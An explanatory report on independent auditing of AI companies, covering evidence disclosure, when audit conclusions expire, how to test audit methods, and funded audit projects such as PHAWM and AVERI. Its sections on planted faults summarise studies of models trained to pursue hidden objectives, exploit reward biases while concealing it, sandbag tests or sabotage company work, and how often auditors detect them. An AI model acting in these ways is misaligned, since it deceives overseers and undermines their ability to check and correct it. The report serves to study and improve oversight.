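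Companies also argue that publishing some evidence would help attackers. For example, a full account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could show others how to do the same. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for having outside evaluators read confidential material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues think confidential evidence can still support public trust if independent experts examine it. They argue that many safety and security details are legitimately secret, and that most people could not interpret them anyway. Investors already rely on accountants who read a company's private books and publish an opinion.

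Cotra thinks the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for audits to focus on verifying companies' claims. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, the way accountants do for checking a claim about revenue. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort on verifying companies' claims, which are mostly too vague to verify, and more on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

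Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

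Cotra accepts that this cannot be complete. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers still have to trust that investigators are not lying about what they found, but Cotra does not want them to have to trust the investigators' judgement on hard scientific questions too. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* similarly separates generating facts from analysing evidence.

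The two positions are closest on routine questions. Two competent auditors who looked at the same server logs would probably agree on whether a filter was on, so outsiders lose little if the logs stay secret. The auditors might well disagree, though, about whether a model has hidden goals. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Where auditors often disagree, an unexplained verdict deserves little trust, however good the expert. This seems to be true of METR's redacted evidence, which has several plausible interpretations.

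Cotra's case for publication is strongest for evidence about safeguards, because everyone benefits if rivals copy a better way to monitor AI agents. It is weaker for evidence about how to speed up AI research, because rivals that copied those methods could bring the danger sooner. Publication should be the default, and a company should have to justify each exception to an outside party. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for such disagreements. Material that stays secret should also go to a second reader outside the company, such as a regulator or another auditor, who can check the first auditor's interpretation. That would not give outside scientists the evidence Cotra wants them to have, but it is better than relying on one organisation's judgement.

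### When a conclusion expires

An audit conclusion can become wrong within a week. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for it to hold. These might include the model version, the safety settings and how people can access the system. Under their proposal, if one of these changes, the conclusion should not be treated as valid until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

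Anthropic used an early condition of this type in its 2025 pilot report. According to METR, the company argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A date can also serve as a condition. METR published its companion review on 5 November 2026, but the verdict of low risk covered only the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so it gave no assurance about models built in the 113 days between.

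Naming an exact version is sometimes too strict. The repair company makes about a thousand changes a year, so each version is live for about nine hours on average. The auditor should instead name the parts that each conclusion depends on, such as the model file, the instructions for rating urgency and the list of tools.

A change is material if it is large enough to require a new check. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus yet on thresholds for AI, including how much a model's abilities must change. They also warn auditors not to overreact to small changes. A practical test is whether the change could make one of the published conclusions false. Raising the system's refund limit from £50 to £500 could do this even if the model stays the same, whereas rewording the help page could not.

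Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company must tell the auditor if an update lowers accuracy on gas leaks by two percentage points or more. It could then release five updates that each lower accuracy by 1.5 points, 7.5 points in total, without having to report any of them. The company should therefore compare each update with the version the auditor tested, not with the previous update.

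### How often to check

Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. They suggest a thorough review of governance, safety culture and incident response plans once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A company also needs a review when it makes decisions about training or releasing a model, or when it has a serious incident. Software should continuously monitor the behaviour, settings and use of live systems, and raise an alert when something departs from what the auditor approved.

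How often a control or behaviour is checked should depend on how much damage a failure would do, as well as how quickly it changes. A control that protects model weights may deserve more frequent checks than a chatbot's tone, even if the control rarely changes and the tone changes every day.

Checks at each public release also miss models that a company uses only internally. METR therefore designed its study of four companies to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies release.

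The company has to warn the auditor about planned changes, but it may fail to notice unplanned ones, such as tenants starting to ask the repair assistant for medical advice. A fixed expiry date helps guard against these. Brundage and colleagues also propose a public tracker showing each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, updated after material changes. Without something like it, a customer could easily find an old favourable report and not know it had lapsed.

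### An update that voids part of a report

On 9 June the repair company replaces the language model behind its assistant with a newer one but keeps its tools, database and staff. The auditor goes through the March findings one by one.

| Finding in March | Status in June | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds or cancellations without the tenant's confirmation | Void | The model decides whether a tenant has confirmed |
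| Equal urgency ratings for imperfect English | Void | The model assigns the ratings |
| No leak found between landlords | Partly valid | The database still blocks access to other landlords' records, but the 500 test conversations used the old model |
| The register lists every model | Void until checked | The new model may be missing from it |
| Switching off takes too long | Still stands | The staff and their permissions are the same |
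| Wrong ratings for gas leaks | Still open | Nobody has shown that the new model does better |

Unfavourable findings, such as the criticisms in the March report, should stay open until the company passes a new test, even if the company argues that a new model cancels them. An update removes the evidence that the assistant was working well, but it provides no evidence that a known fault has gone. If updates cancelled unfavourable findings, the company could clear its record by releasing one.

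The auditor adds a dated notice to the public summary and repeats the test with 1,000 pairs of messages. This time the fluent versions are rated "urgent" 430 times and the versions in imperfect English 385 times. If the ratings differed in 95 pairs, the confidence interval for the 4.5-point gap runs from 2.6 to 6.4, so the new model has clearly failed a test that the old one passed. With only a yearly audit, the problem could have gone unnoticed until the following March, while tenants who write imperfect English waited longer for urgent repairs.

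## Testing whether an audit method works

The June retest found a fault that the auditor already knew how to look for. It did not show what the audit had missed, or whether another auditor would have given the repair company the same grades. Finding that out requires testing the audit method itself. Whether a method works involves at least five questions, which need different studies.

| Question | Study that would answer it |
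|---|---|
| Does the method cover what matters? | Collect real failures from a source the method's designers did not use, and count how many fall under one of its checks |
| Do two auditors reach the same grade? | Two teams audit the same organisation without conferring |
| Does it find faults that are there? | Somebody hides known faults, and auditors search without knowing what or where they are |
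| Does it raise false alarms? | The same search, with some systems that contain no planted fault |
| Are organisations safer afterwards? | A random half of a group of organisations gets the audit, and researchers later compare both halves |

An audit method can do well on one test and badly on another. An auditor who fails every system will catch all the faulty ones, but will also fail the sound ones. Two auditors who give every company the same grade will always agree, even when the companies' risks differ. Brundage and colleagues compared their risk categories with 300 reported incidents. This tested the categories' coverage, but it provides little evidence of whether an auditor using them would have noticed those problems in time.

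### Most methods come without a test

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, documentation templates and audit procedures. Only 82 of them (36 per cent) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tool was usable or effective. The reviewers accepted even a hypothetical case study as evidence, so fewer than 82 tools had been tried in a real organisation.

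*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools. Most evaluations tested usability, meaning how easily people can use the tool, and relied on small qualitative studies in a laboratory setting. Few addressed the harder question of effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as the extent to which using the tool causes the result its makers want. A team might find a fairness checklist easy to fill in and then launch the same product it would have launched without it. Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety and ended their search in December 2022, so the balance may have shifted since.

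### The Carnegie Mellon tests

Kim and Kuehnert, who led the review of 226 tools, also led the work on the housing tool. Kim and colleagues turned the gaps in existing tools into five design requirements. An audit procedure should:

- examine both the process of building a system and its outcomes
- cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects
- give clear instructions
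- end in concrete recommendations
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The researchers tried to meet the last requirement with two pilots and six expert interviews.

The first pilot concerned a tool for tagging business documents at a private company with more than a thousand employees. The tool got a poor reception in testing, and the company withdrew it before deploying it. The researchers interviewed four people who between them filled the roles of leader, designer, developer and deployer, but none of the tool's intended users. They learned that managers had pushed for the tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff it was supposed to help, and its designer spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". The researchers argue that an audit at the idea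 stage would have made the failure cheaper.

Seven people were interviewed about the housing tool, which was still in testing. One end-user wanted concrete information about the tool's later effects but had no way to get it. The same person found many of the questions far removed from their work and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

Only the second pilot tested a procedure that already existed. The researchers used the first to design the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the interview questions, so the procedure was bound to suit the tool audited in that pilot fairly well. They also carried out both pilots themselves, so the pilots don't show how well other people could follow the instructions.

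The six experts came from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. Each heard a ten-minute presentation and then gave an opinion, without trying the procedure. Most thought it comprehensive and easy to learn. Three expected errors from auditors' uneven skills, from inconsistent judgements, or from auditors not knowing in advance what information they would need. One of them warned that the errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another repeatedly called the procedure too high-level. A lawyer in the car industry could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

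Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on outcomes in either pilot, did not follow the organisations to see whether anything improved, and found their experts through their own contacts and those people's contacts. Part of their funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance and could benefit if such procedures are widely adopted.

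This is reasonable evidence that the procedure is usable, since outsiders put the questions to staff at two very different organisations and got informative answers. It is much weaker evidence that the procedure is effective, because nobody knows how many problems it missed, or whether a few hours of unstructured conversation with the same people would have revealed just as many. The researchers point out that the problems they found match those in earlier studies, which makes the findings more believable but also means an experienced researcher might have guessed them beforehand.

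### Whether two auditors agree

Researchers can test the experts' worry about inconsistent judgements by measuring how often two auditors assign the same grade from the maturity matrix. Kim and colleagues give no figure for this. They do report that two of them largely agreed when they separately labelled the themes in three interview transcripts, but this was a check on their analysis of the interviews.

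A small security study comes closer. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors use the same public files to score 15 security controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source AI projects. The assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60 per cent) and differed by more than one point only once.

Some of that agreement was luck. Given how often each assessor used each score, they would have agreed 32 per cent of the time by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

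κ = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 only just counts as "moderate". If one-point differences count as partial agreement, kappa rises to between 0.58 and 0.73, depending on how much credit they are given.

The assessors mostly disagreed when a document described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. For example, one assessor scored a project's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2. Huang and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to dominate their results, because nearly all are a single point. This reasoning would not apply to the Carnegie Mellon procedure, where the lowest grade decides the conclusion. In seven of the twelve disagreements, only one assessor gave the control the lowest possible score. Whether a company with one doubtful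 practice passes could therefore depend on the auditor.

Scorers agree more on simpler questions, and whether a company has published a fact is easier to settle than whether its emergency plan is "sufficient". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much AI companies disclose, and pairs of researchers independently gave the same score in 89.4 per cent of 1,300 cases. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), agreement was 85.2 per cent, with a kappa of 0.67. But two scorers can agree because they are missing the same information. When the 2025 researchers showed companies their first scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of about 19 of the 100 indicators each.

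In the 1990s, assessors began to grade companies' software development practices on a four-point scale. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, describes how to test whether assessors agree. They attend the same interviews and read the same documents, then grade separately before discussing their grades. El Emam used 70 sets of ratings from 19 projects in seven organisations to work out what level of agreement was normal.

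This design tests whether assessors interpret the same evidence in the same way, but not whether they would have collected the same evidence. That matters in an AI audit because the auditor chooses whom to interview and which records to sample. Two teams could each collect their own evidence, but El Emam warns that interviewees may learn the "right" answers from the first team. One way around this would be to have half the staff meet team A first and the other half meet team B first. Separate interviews also cost more.

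An agreement study can also show which parts of a method need rewriting. El Emam, Briand and Smith had two assessors grade 15 software processes, and agreement on six of them fell below the minimum level. In three of those six, one assessor's consistent bias caused the disagreement. Training might correct such a bias, but if assessors disagree because a word is vague, the method needs a better definition.

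### Searching for faults that somebody planted

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong, so to measure how often auditors find real faults, researchers need cases where they already know what the faults are. The simplest way to get such a case is to create the fault themselves.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases in the scoring system that rewards a model during training, and had learned not to reveal this. Four teams of auditors who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the team that failed had no access to the training data. The exercise is evidence that access matters, but four teams and one hidden objective are too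 few to establish a success rate.

Human auditors can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version in which AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early theory. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this test while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar test.

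Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the most useful extra tool, which got a second AI model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58 per cent. But the tool's usefulness depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With it, the investigator found more than 80 per cent of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but the tool gave little or no advantage on the hardest models. Detection rates therefore depend on the planted faults as well as the audit method, so a company could make its auditor look excellent by planting faults that are easy to find.

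Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the investigator, because it used them too little or could not tell useful results from noise. A similar problem is likely in organisational audits. Good interview questions and a sound sampling plan may still lead to a poor conclusion, so a test has to cover the whole audit procedure.

### False alarms

Every model in that set had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The results therefore don't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

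*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included harmless models in a test of whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it can. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless decoys, some of which had odd behaviours such as switching languages. With 160 person-hours, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

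The preparers were trying hard to fool the investigators, and Taylor and colleagues do not offer a general error rate because they had only one team of investigators and few models. Still, the result is a reason for caution about audits that report only how many problems they found. False alarms do the most damage when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 companies hide a serious fault, and a method flags nine of them but also flags 18 of the 90 sound companies. Of the 27 flagged companies, 18, or two-thirds, would be sound.

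Anthropic has tested a lighter version of its pre-release assessment in the same way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who does the same job in real assessments had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in single transcripts was lost among thousands of others.

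This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and five models is a very small sample. Detecting all three saboteurs is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and clearing both of the other models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent. An auditor should ask how often such an assessment catches a model that is concealing its goals, and this test provides only part of the answer.

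### Planting faults in an organisation

A company-wide audit also depends on records, interviews and habits, so a full test would have to hide faults there too. At the repair company, the chief executive and an outside referee could remove one live model from the register, delete the approval for one release, and take away the duty engineer's permission to switch off the assistant while a second engineer secretly kept that permission. They would seal a list of the faults before the auditors arrived, and the referee would keep it.

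Very few people could know about the list of planted faults, since staff who knew might drop hints. Interviewees would have to be unaware of the faults, so that no employee had to lie to the auditors. Dangerous faults would go into a copy of the live system. The auditors would need to agree in advance that some of their audits might be tests, and nobody could publish a report until the referee had separated the planted faults from the real ones.

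False alarms are harder to count in a company than in a set of models. A real company has faults that nobody planted, so when auditors report something that was not planted, the referee has to investigate it before counting it as a false alarm. The test should also include innocent oddities, such as a risk assessment written up late but dated truthfully, to see whether the auditors judge them fairly.

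Some failings are impossible to plant, such as a habit of punishing people who report bad news. To test for these, researchers could give auditors a company's records from shortly before a known failure, along with records from similar companies that had no known failure, and ask which company was in trouble. The eleven months during which Anthropic's filters were off for contractors would make a good case, if the company released the records. The test would only work if the auditors had not heard of the incident and any AI tools they used had not learned about it in training.

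### Whether organisations are safer afterwards

Even an audit that finds every fault does no good if nobody repairs them. One way to test whether audits help is to check whether organisations with better grades have better results. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) did this for one part of software development, using assessments of 56 projects over two years. Higher grades were associated with higher productivity, but only in organisations with more than 50 IT staff. The grades did not predict any other performance measure, such as keeping to budget.

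A correlation like this would not prove that audits help, because a well-run company tends to have both good grades and few accidents. Kim and colleagues accept that a true test of effectiveness would be randomised and follow organisations over time, but left it for later work. An example plan for such a study of their procedure follows.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Sample | 130 organisations that use an AI assistant to handle requests from customers or tenants, with equal numbers above and below 50 IT staff |
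| Comparison group | A random half gets the audit at once; the other half carries on as usual and gets a free audit at the end |
| Main outcome | Whether the organisation fails an unannounced safety test, run by people who do not know which half it is in |
| Other outcomes | Confirmed harm to users, the share of recommendations carried out, and the cost to both sides |
| Duration | Two years, with the safety test at the start, after one year and at the end |
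| Agreement | A second team repeats 20 of the audits from the beginning |
| Detection and false alarms | A referee plants faults in 20 other audited organisations and removes them once the auditors finish |

The sample size depends on how much the audit might help. Suppose half of the unaudited organisations would fail the final test, and the audit cuts that to a quarter. The study then needs about 58 organisations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Starting with 65 in each group allows for one in ten dropping out. If the audit reduced failures only from 50 to 40 per cent, each group would need about 390, and the study would probably be too expensive.

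The main outcome should be the result of the safety test, which puts every organisation through the same exercise: a drill to switch the assistant off, several hundred messages about the most dangerous requests, and attempts to extract another customer's planted record. The researchers would publish the pass marks before the study began. The organisation's grade on the maturity matrix is a poor measure because audited companies will have seen the matrix and could improve their paperwork to suit it. Reported incidents are also a poor measure because a company that starts monitoring its assistant properly after an audit may find more of them.

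They would also have to keep the audit procedure unchanged for two years, although Berman and colleagues point out that AI tools and the work they are meant to improve change constantly. The result would apply only to organisations willing to take part, which may be the ones that least need an audit.

There are too few frontier developers for a study like this. A large developer could instead list its internal AI systems and have a referee draw lots for the order in which auditors examine them. For the first year or so, the systems still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Staff who work on several systems would carry lessons from audited systems to those still waiting, so the study would tend to understate the benefit of the audits.

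## How research projects and their funders develop audit methods

Research grants and donations often fund new audit methods, because developing a method costs money long before any auditor can charge for using it. Typically, a researcher notices a gap in existing methods, builds a prototype and finds an organisation willing to try it. If the pilot goes well, the project releases its materials, and people outside the project may start using them.

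Projects can stall at any of these stages. In November 2025, the project described in *Social Audits of AI* (Kumar and Khullar, 2025) was still near the beginning. Kumar and Khullar had a partner, the health non-profit Noora Health, but were still asking how communities might lead evaluations of the AI systems that affect them. The five projects below have had longer and may have got further.

| Project | Funder or host | Sum | Product | Test | Known users |
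|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAWM, led by the University of Glasgow | Responsible AI UK, a research programme | £3.5 million over 47 months | Free online tool and guide for auditors without AI training | Workshops on health, heritage and search systems | Project partners |
| University College London's access tool | Grants programme of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator | Not stated | Planned tool for choosing how much access an audit needs | None reported | None named |
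| Audits of general-purpose systems | Obvia, a research network in Quebec | Not stated | Planned review of audit practice and its problems | None reported | None named |
| Carnegie Mellon procedure | The US standards institute NIST, and a university centre sponsored by PwC | Not stated | Interview questions, maturity matrix and report template | Two pilots and six expert interviews | The two pilot organisations |
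| AVERI, a US non-profit | Charitable funds, individuals and an insurance company | $7.5 million by January 2026 | The four AI Assurance Levels; a way to test models in secret | One Google model | Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in the same pilot |

### Patients and parents as auditors

Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) began in May 2024 as one of three projects sharing £12 million, according to The Data Lab's *£3.5 million participatory AI auditing project to empower sector stakeholders* (2024). It aims to let people without AI expertise carry out audits, especially those affected by a system's decisions.

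*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, a 2024 study of audit tools, found that most research concerned toolkits for evaluating AI systems. It recommended developing ways for communities to take part in audits, since they may think of harms that auditors overlook.

One of PHAWM's test cases is SPARRA, a system that NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients will need emergency hospital care within a year. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) sets out a four-stage procedure, which would work like this for SPARRA.

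1. The organisation that starts the audit, called the instigator, describes the system in plain language. It might explain which records SPARRA uses and which doctors see the scores.
2. The instigator invites people who use the system and people it affects, such as doctors and patients.
3. Each participant lists good and bad impacts, chooses a way to measure them and decides what result would be acceptable. The system then passes or fails by that participant's criteria.
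4. The instigator collects the results and uses them to write an action plan.

The released tool, the PHAWM Workbench, takes participants through these stages online. An organisation can use it on a system it has built or is thinking of buying. The tool comes with a guide, the PHAWM Methodology. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, present a prototype of the guide as a branching diagram. Auditors say whether the system makes predictions or generates content, then whether their access to it is "transparent", "translucent" or "opaque", and the diagram shows them suitable steps. Definitions pop up when they point at a technical word.

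Participants set their own criteria, so each could reach a different verdict on the same system. This is useful if the instigator wants to know who is unhappy and why, but it doesn't give outsiders a single conclusion to rely on. The instigator also picks the participants, describes the system to them and decides what to do about their complaints. If the instigator runs the system, the exercise is closer to an internal audit with outside advisers than to a third-party audit. The instigator could fix some of these problems by letting a patients' group choose the participants and by publishing every verdict.

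Participants may also arrive too late to influence the most important choice, the system's goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs instead of medical need. Less had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting something closer to need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An audit of how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have missed this. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to ask who set the system's goal, who gains from it and who can contest the results.

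### What the participants found and missed

*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on SPARRA that PHAWM ran in late 2024. The researchers chose 12 participants from 96 applicants, giving priority to people from marginalised groups. The participants found it fairly easy to think of harms. They were most worried that patients with few resources would get inaccurate scores and therefore late diagnoses.

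Measuring that harm was much harder. One proposal was to compare the average scores of patients with few resources with those of other patients, but equal averages can be misleading. Suppose 20 per cent of poorer patients and 10 per cent of the rest need emergency care in a year. If SPARRA gave both groups an average risk of 12 per cent, it would pass the test while badly underestimating the risk to poorer patients. A better test would compare each group's predicted risk with its actual rate of emergency admissions.

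For either test, the auditor needs to identify the poorer patients. Participants wanted to use income or employment status, but SPARRA's data includes neither. Missing data like this can stall an audit even if everyone cooperates. The auditor should then report the harm as unmeasured, and the organisation may have to collect more data before anyone can assess it.

In a later paper, *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) describe workshops with 17 people on SPARRA and on a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their carers. They report that participants named impacts missing from current lists of AI harms. This is good evidence for involving stakeholders in audits, since an auditor who starts from a published list would probably not have tested for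 those impacts.

The participants also disliked having to choose between pass and fail. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that they suggested a third option for impacts that fit neither. Yet the university's description of the tool released that February mentions only pass and fail. Adding the third option would be easy and would let participants record harms that nobody can measure yet.

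PHAWM researchers also helped to run a test with a planted fault, described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-one people audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles. They first tried a crude keyword search, then an AI ranking that gave visibly better results. They noticed that most of its "famous doctors" were men and most were dead. In the last task, they searched for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to a biography that normally ranked 17th, which lifted it into the top five.

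Participants at first accepted the list as genuine, even though only five results were on the screen. They became suspicious only after the researchers had repeatedly prompted them to look at individual results. Rezk and colleagues think participants had come to trust the AI ranking so much by then that they stopped checking it. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, and there was no comparison group of experts, who might have missed the biography too. Most participants were students or researchers, so patients or pensioners might behave differently. Still, an organiser of a participatory audit would be wise to have participants examine results one at a time, and to plant a fault or two to see whether they are paying attention.

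Two other projects give untrained auditors more help. *WeAudit* (2025) is a system for investigating, discussing and reporting harmful images, which 45 people used for three weeks to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), 71 students audited AI systems both with and without AI agents that suggest scenarios, flag failures and draft reports. Such help could save a lot of time, but the Tylenol test is a reason to check whether people also become less alert when they work with a convincing AI agent.

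PHAWM now has to get people outside the project to use its tool. Its partners include Public Health Scotland, the National Library of Scotland and Wikimedia, but it has announced no outside users. It is too early to call this a failure, because the tool had been out for less than ten months by December 2026, the project runs until 2028, and training and support for certification are still in development. The Data Lab, Scotland's innovation centre for AI, is responsible for helping to distribute the training materials. PHAWM has released anonymous transcripts from two heritage workshops held in August 2025, so other researchers can check its interpretation of what participants wanted.

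### Projects whose results are hard to find

University College London's project examines how much access an audit needs, which auditors and companies often argue about. A tool that answered this question could help a hospital decide whether testing a product's outputs is enough or whether to insist on seeing the training data. According to ICO's *Research on a tool to identify the adequate level of access*, the work was a first step in investigating an "Algorithm Certification Service", a collaboration that involved Cisco, Unilever and the Alan Turing Institute.

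The ICO lists the project as "ongoing" and gives no dates, funding amount or results. The entry is probably old, because it names the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a collaborator, and the government renamed that body in early 2024. The project may have produced something useful that the ICO never added. But Hurel and colleagues found in 2026 that there was still no agreed interpretation of "sufficient access", so the tool has evidently not led to one.

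Obvia's *An Actionable Audit for General-Purpose AI Systems* describes a two-year project led by Dominic Martin of the Université du Québec à Montréal. The project's questions are how an audit of a general-purpose system should differ from an impact assessment, how auditors can work without settled norms, and how anyone can audit a system with almost unlimited uses. The first year was for reviewing current practice. Obvia gives no results, and the description dates from when ChatGPT was new. Other researchers have since proposed answers. Mökander and colleagues, for example, divide the work into three audits.

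Outsiders can't tell whether either project failed, finished quietly or is still going, so another team may apply for money to build the same thing. A funder could prevent this by publishing a single page at the end of each grant that gives the dates, the cost, what the project made, who tried it and why it stopped.

### AVERI and the double-blind test

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. It designs and promotes audits of frontier developers but doesn't plan to run them as a business. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. That budget is about $460,000 per person per year including all costs, so work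 on frontier audits is expensive even without the cost of conducting them.

Much of AVERI's early work was writing documents. It set out the assurance levels and helped write AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard, which might specify when auditors should see information about training and whether they should use company laptops. AVERI also works on tools such as BenchRisk, which rates the quality of tests. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private tests without publishing them.

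In August 2026, AVERI helped try out a more ambitious method, the double-blind test. It uses a secure computing environment to hide the questions from the company and the model's weights from the tester.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains how a company's model can be tested inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer. The company and the tester first agree on the code that will run, and the enclave then produces evidence that it is running only that code. The model's weights and the tester's questions go in encrypted, and only the agreed recipient can read the results. If the company's code contains trade secrets, the company can black out those sections, provided they use only approved functions that cannot send the questions out.

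Audit tools can take years to develop. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that PySyft, the open-source software behind the test, took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors. The 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions. Two years later, AVERI used the software to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own questions.

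Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class" model. "Frontier class" is a generous description, since Google had introduced the model as the cheapest in its family. The model also fitted on a single chip, whereas larger models would need a cluster. Some of Google's code was too hard to convert, so AVERI had to accept code it could not fully inspect. Google's own services also signed the evidence about what the enclave was running, so a sceptic must still rely partly on Google's word.

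A pilot is supposed to find such problems, so they don't make this one a failure. MINT Research reports that the extra computing cost was under 5 per cent. Standard contracts could reduce the larger expense, which was the people needed for legal agreements and code review. But the public learned only that the method ran, because AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score. The method keeps the questions secret, but the auditor still gets only black-box evidence about the model and learns nothing about how the company is run.

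### What to ask of a seed project

A seed grant is a small sum for testing whether an idea deserves more funding. The PHAWM project's budget averages about £74,000 a month, so a £50,000 grant would last a project of that size about three weeks. That is too little to pay for a trial of whether audits make organisations safer.

A small grant can still pay for a useful test. PHAWM paid participants £40 for each SPARRA workshop, which comes to £1,240 for attendances of 12, 10 and 9. Paying the 21 people in the search workshops cost £840. Staff time costs far more, but a small team could afford to plant a few faults and see whether people using its method find them. A funder with £50,000 to give could reasonably ask for the following.

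| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| One gap, stated in a sentence | A vague aim such as "improving AI accountability" gives nobody a way to tell whether the project worked |
| A partner's written agreement to provide specified data and staff time | Many organisations like the idea of an audit until someone asks for the records |
| A small test with planted faults and some sound cases | Participants' praise does not show that the method finds anything |
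| £10,000 set aside for strangers to try the method | Developers can fill gaps in their own instructions without noticing |
| Publication of the materials and the result, good or bad | The next team can avoid the same mistake |

Funding for people outside the project to try the procedure is the most unusual request and perhaps the most valuable. The Carnegie Mellon pilots included no such trial. Watching a council's audit team use the procedure for two days would reveal more than another round of expert opinions.

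Finding a partner is often harder than building the prototype, so it helps to ask for something the partner can easily give. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, wants outsiders to examine models during training, because warning signs may appear then and disappear before release. MINT Research reports that Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, or with the data between two nearby versions of a model. Companies risk less by sharing old material, and auditors can still use it to test their method.

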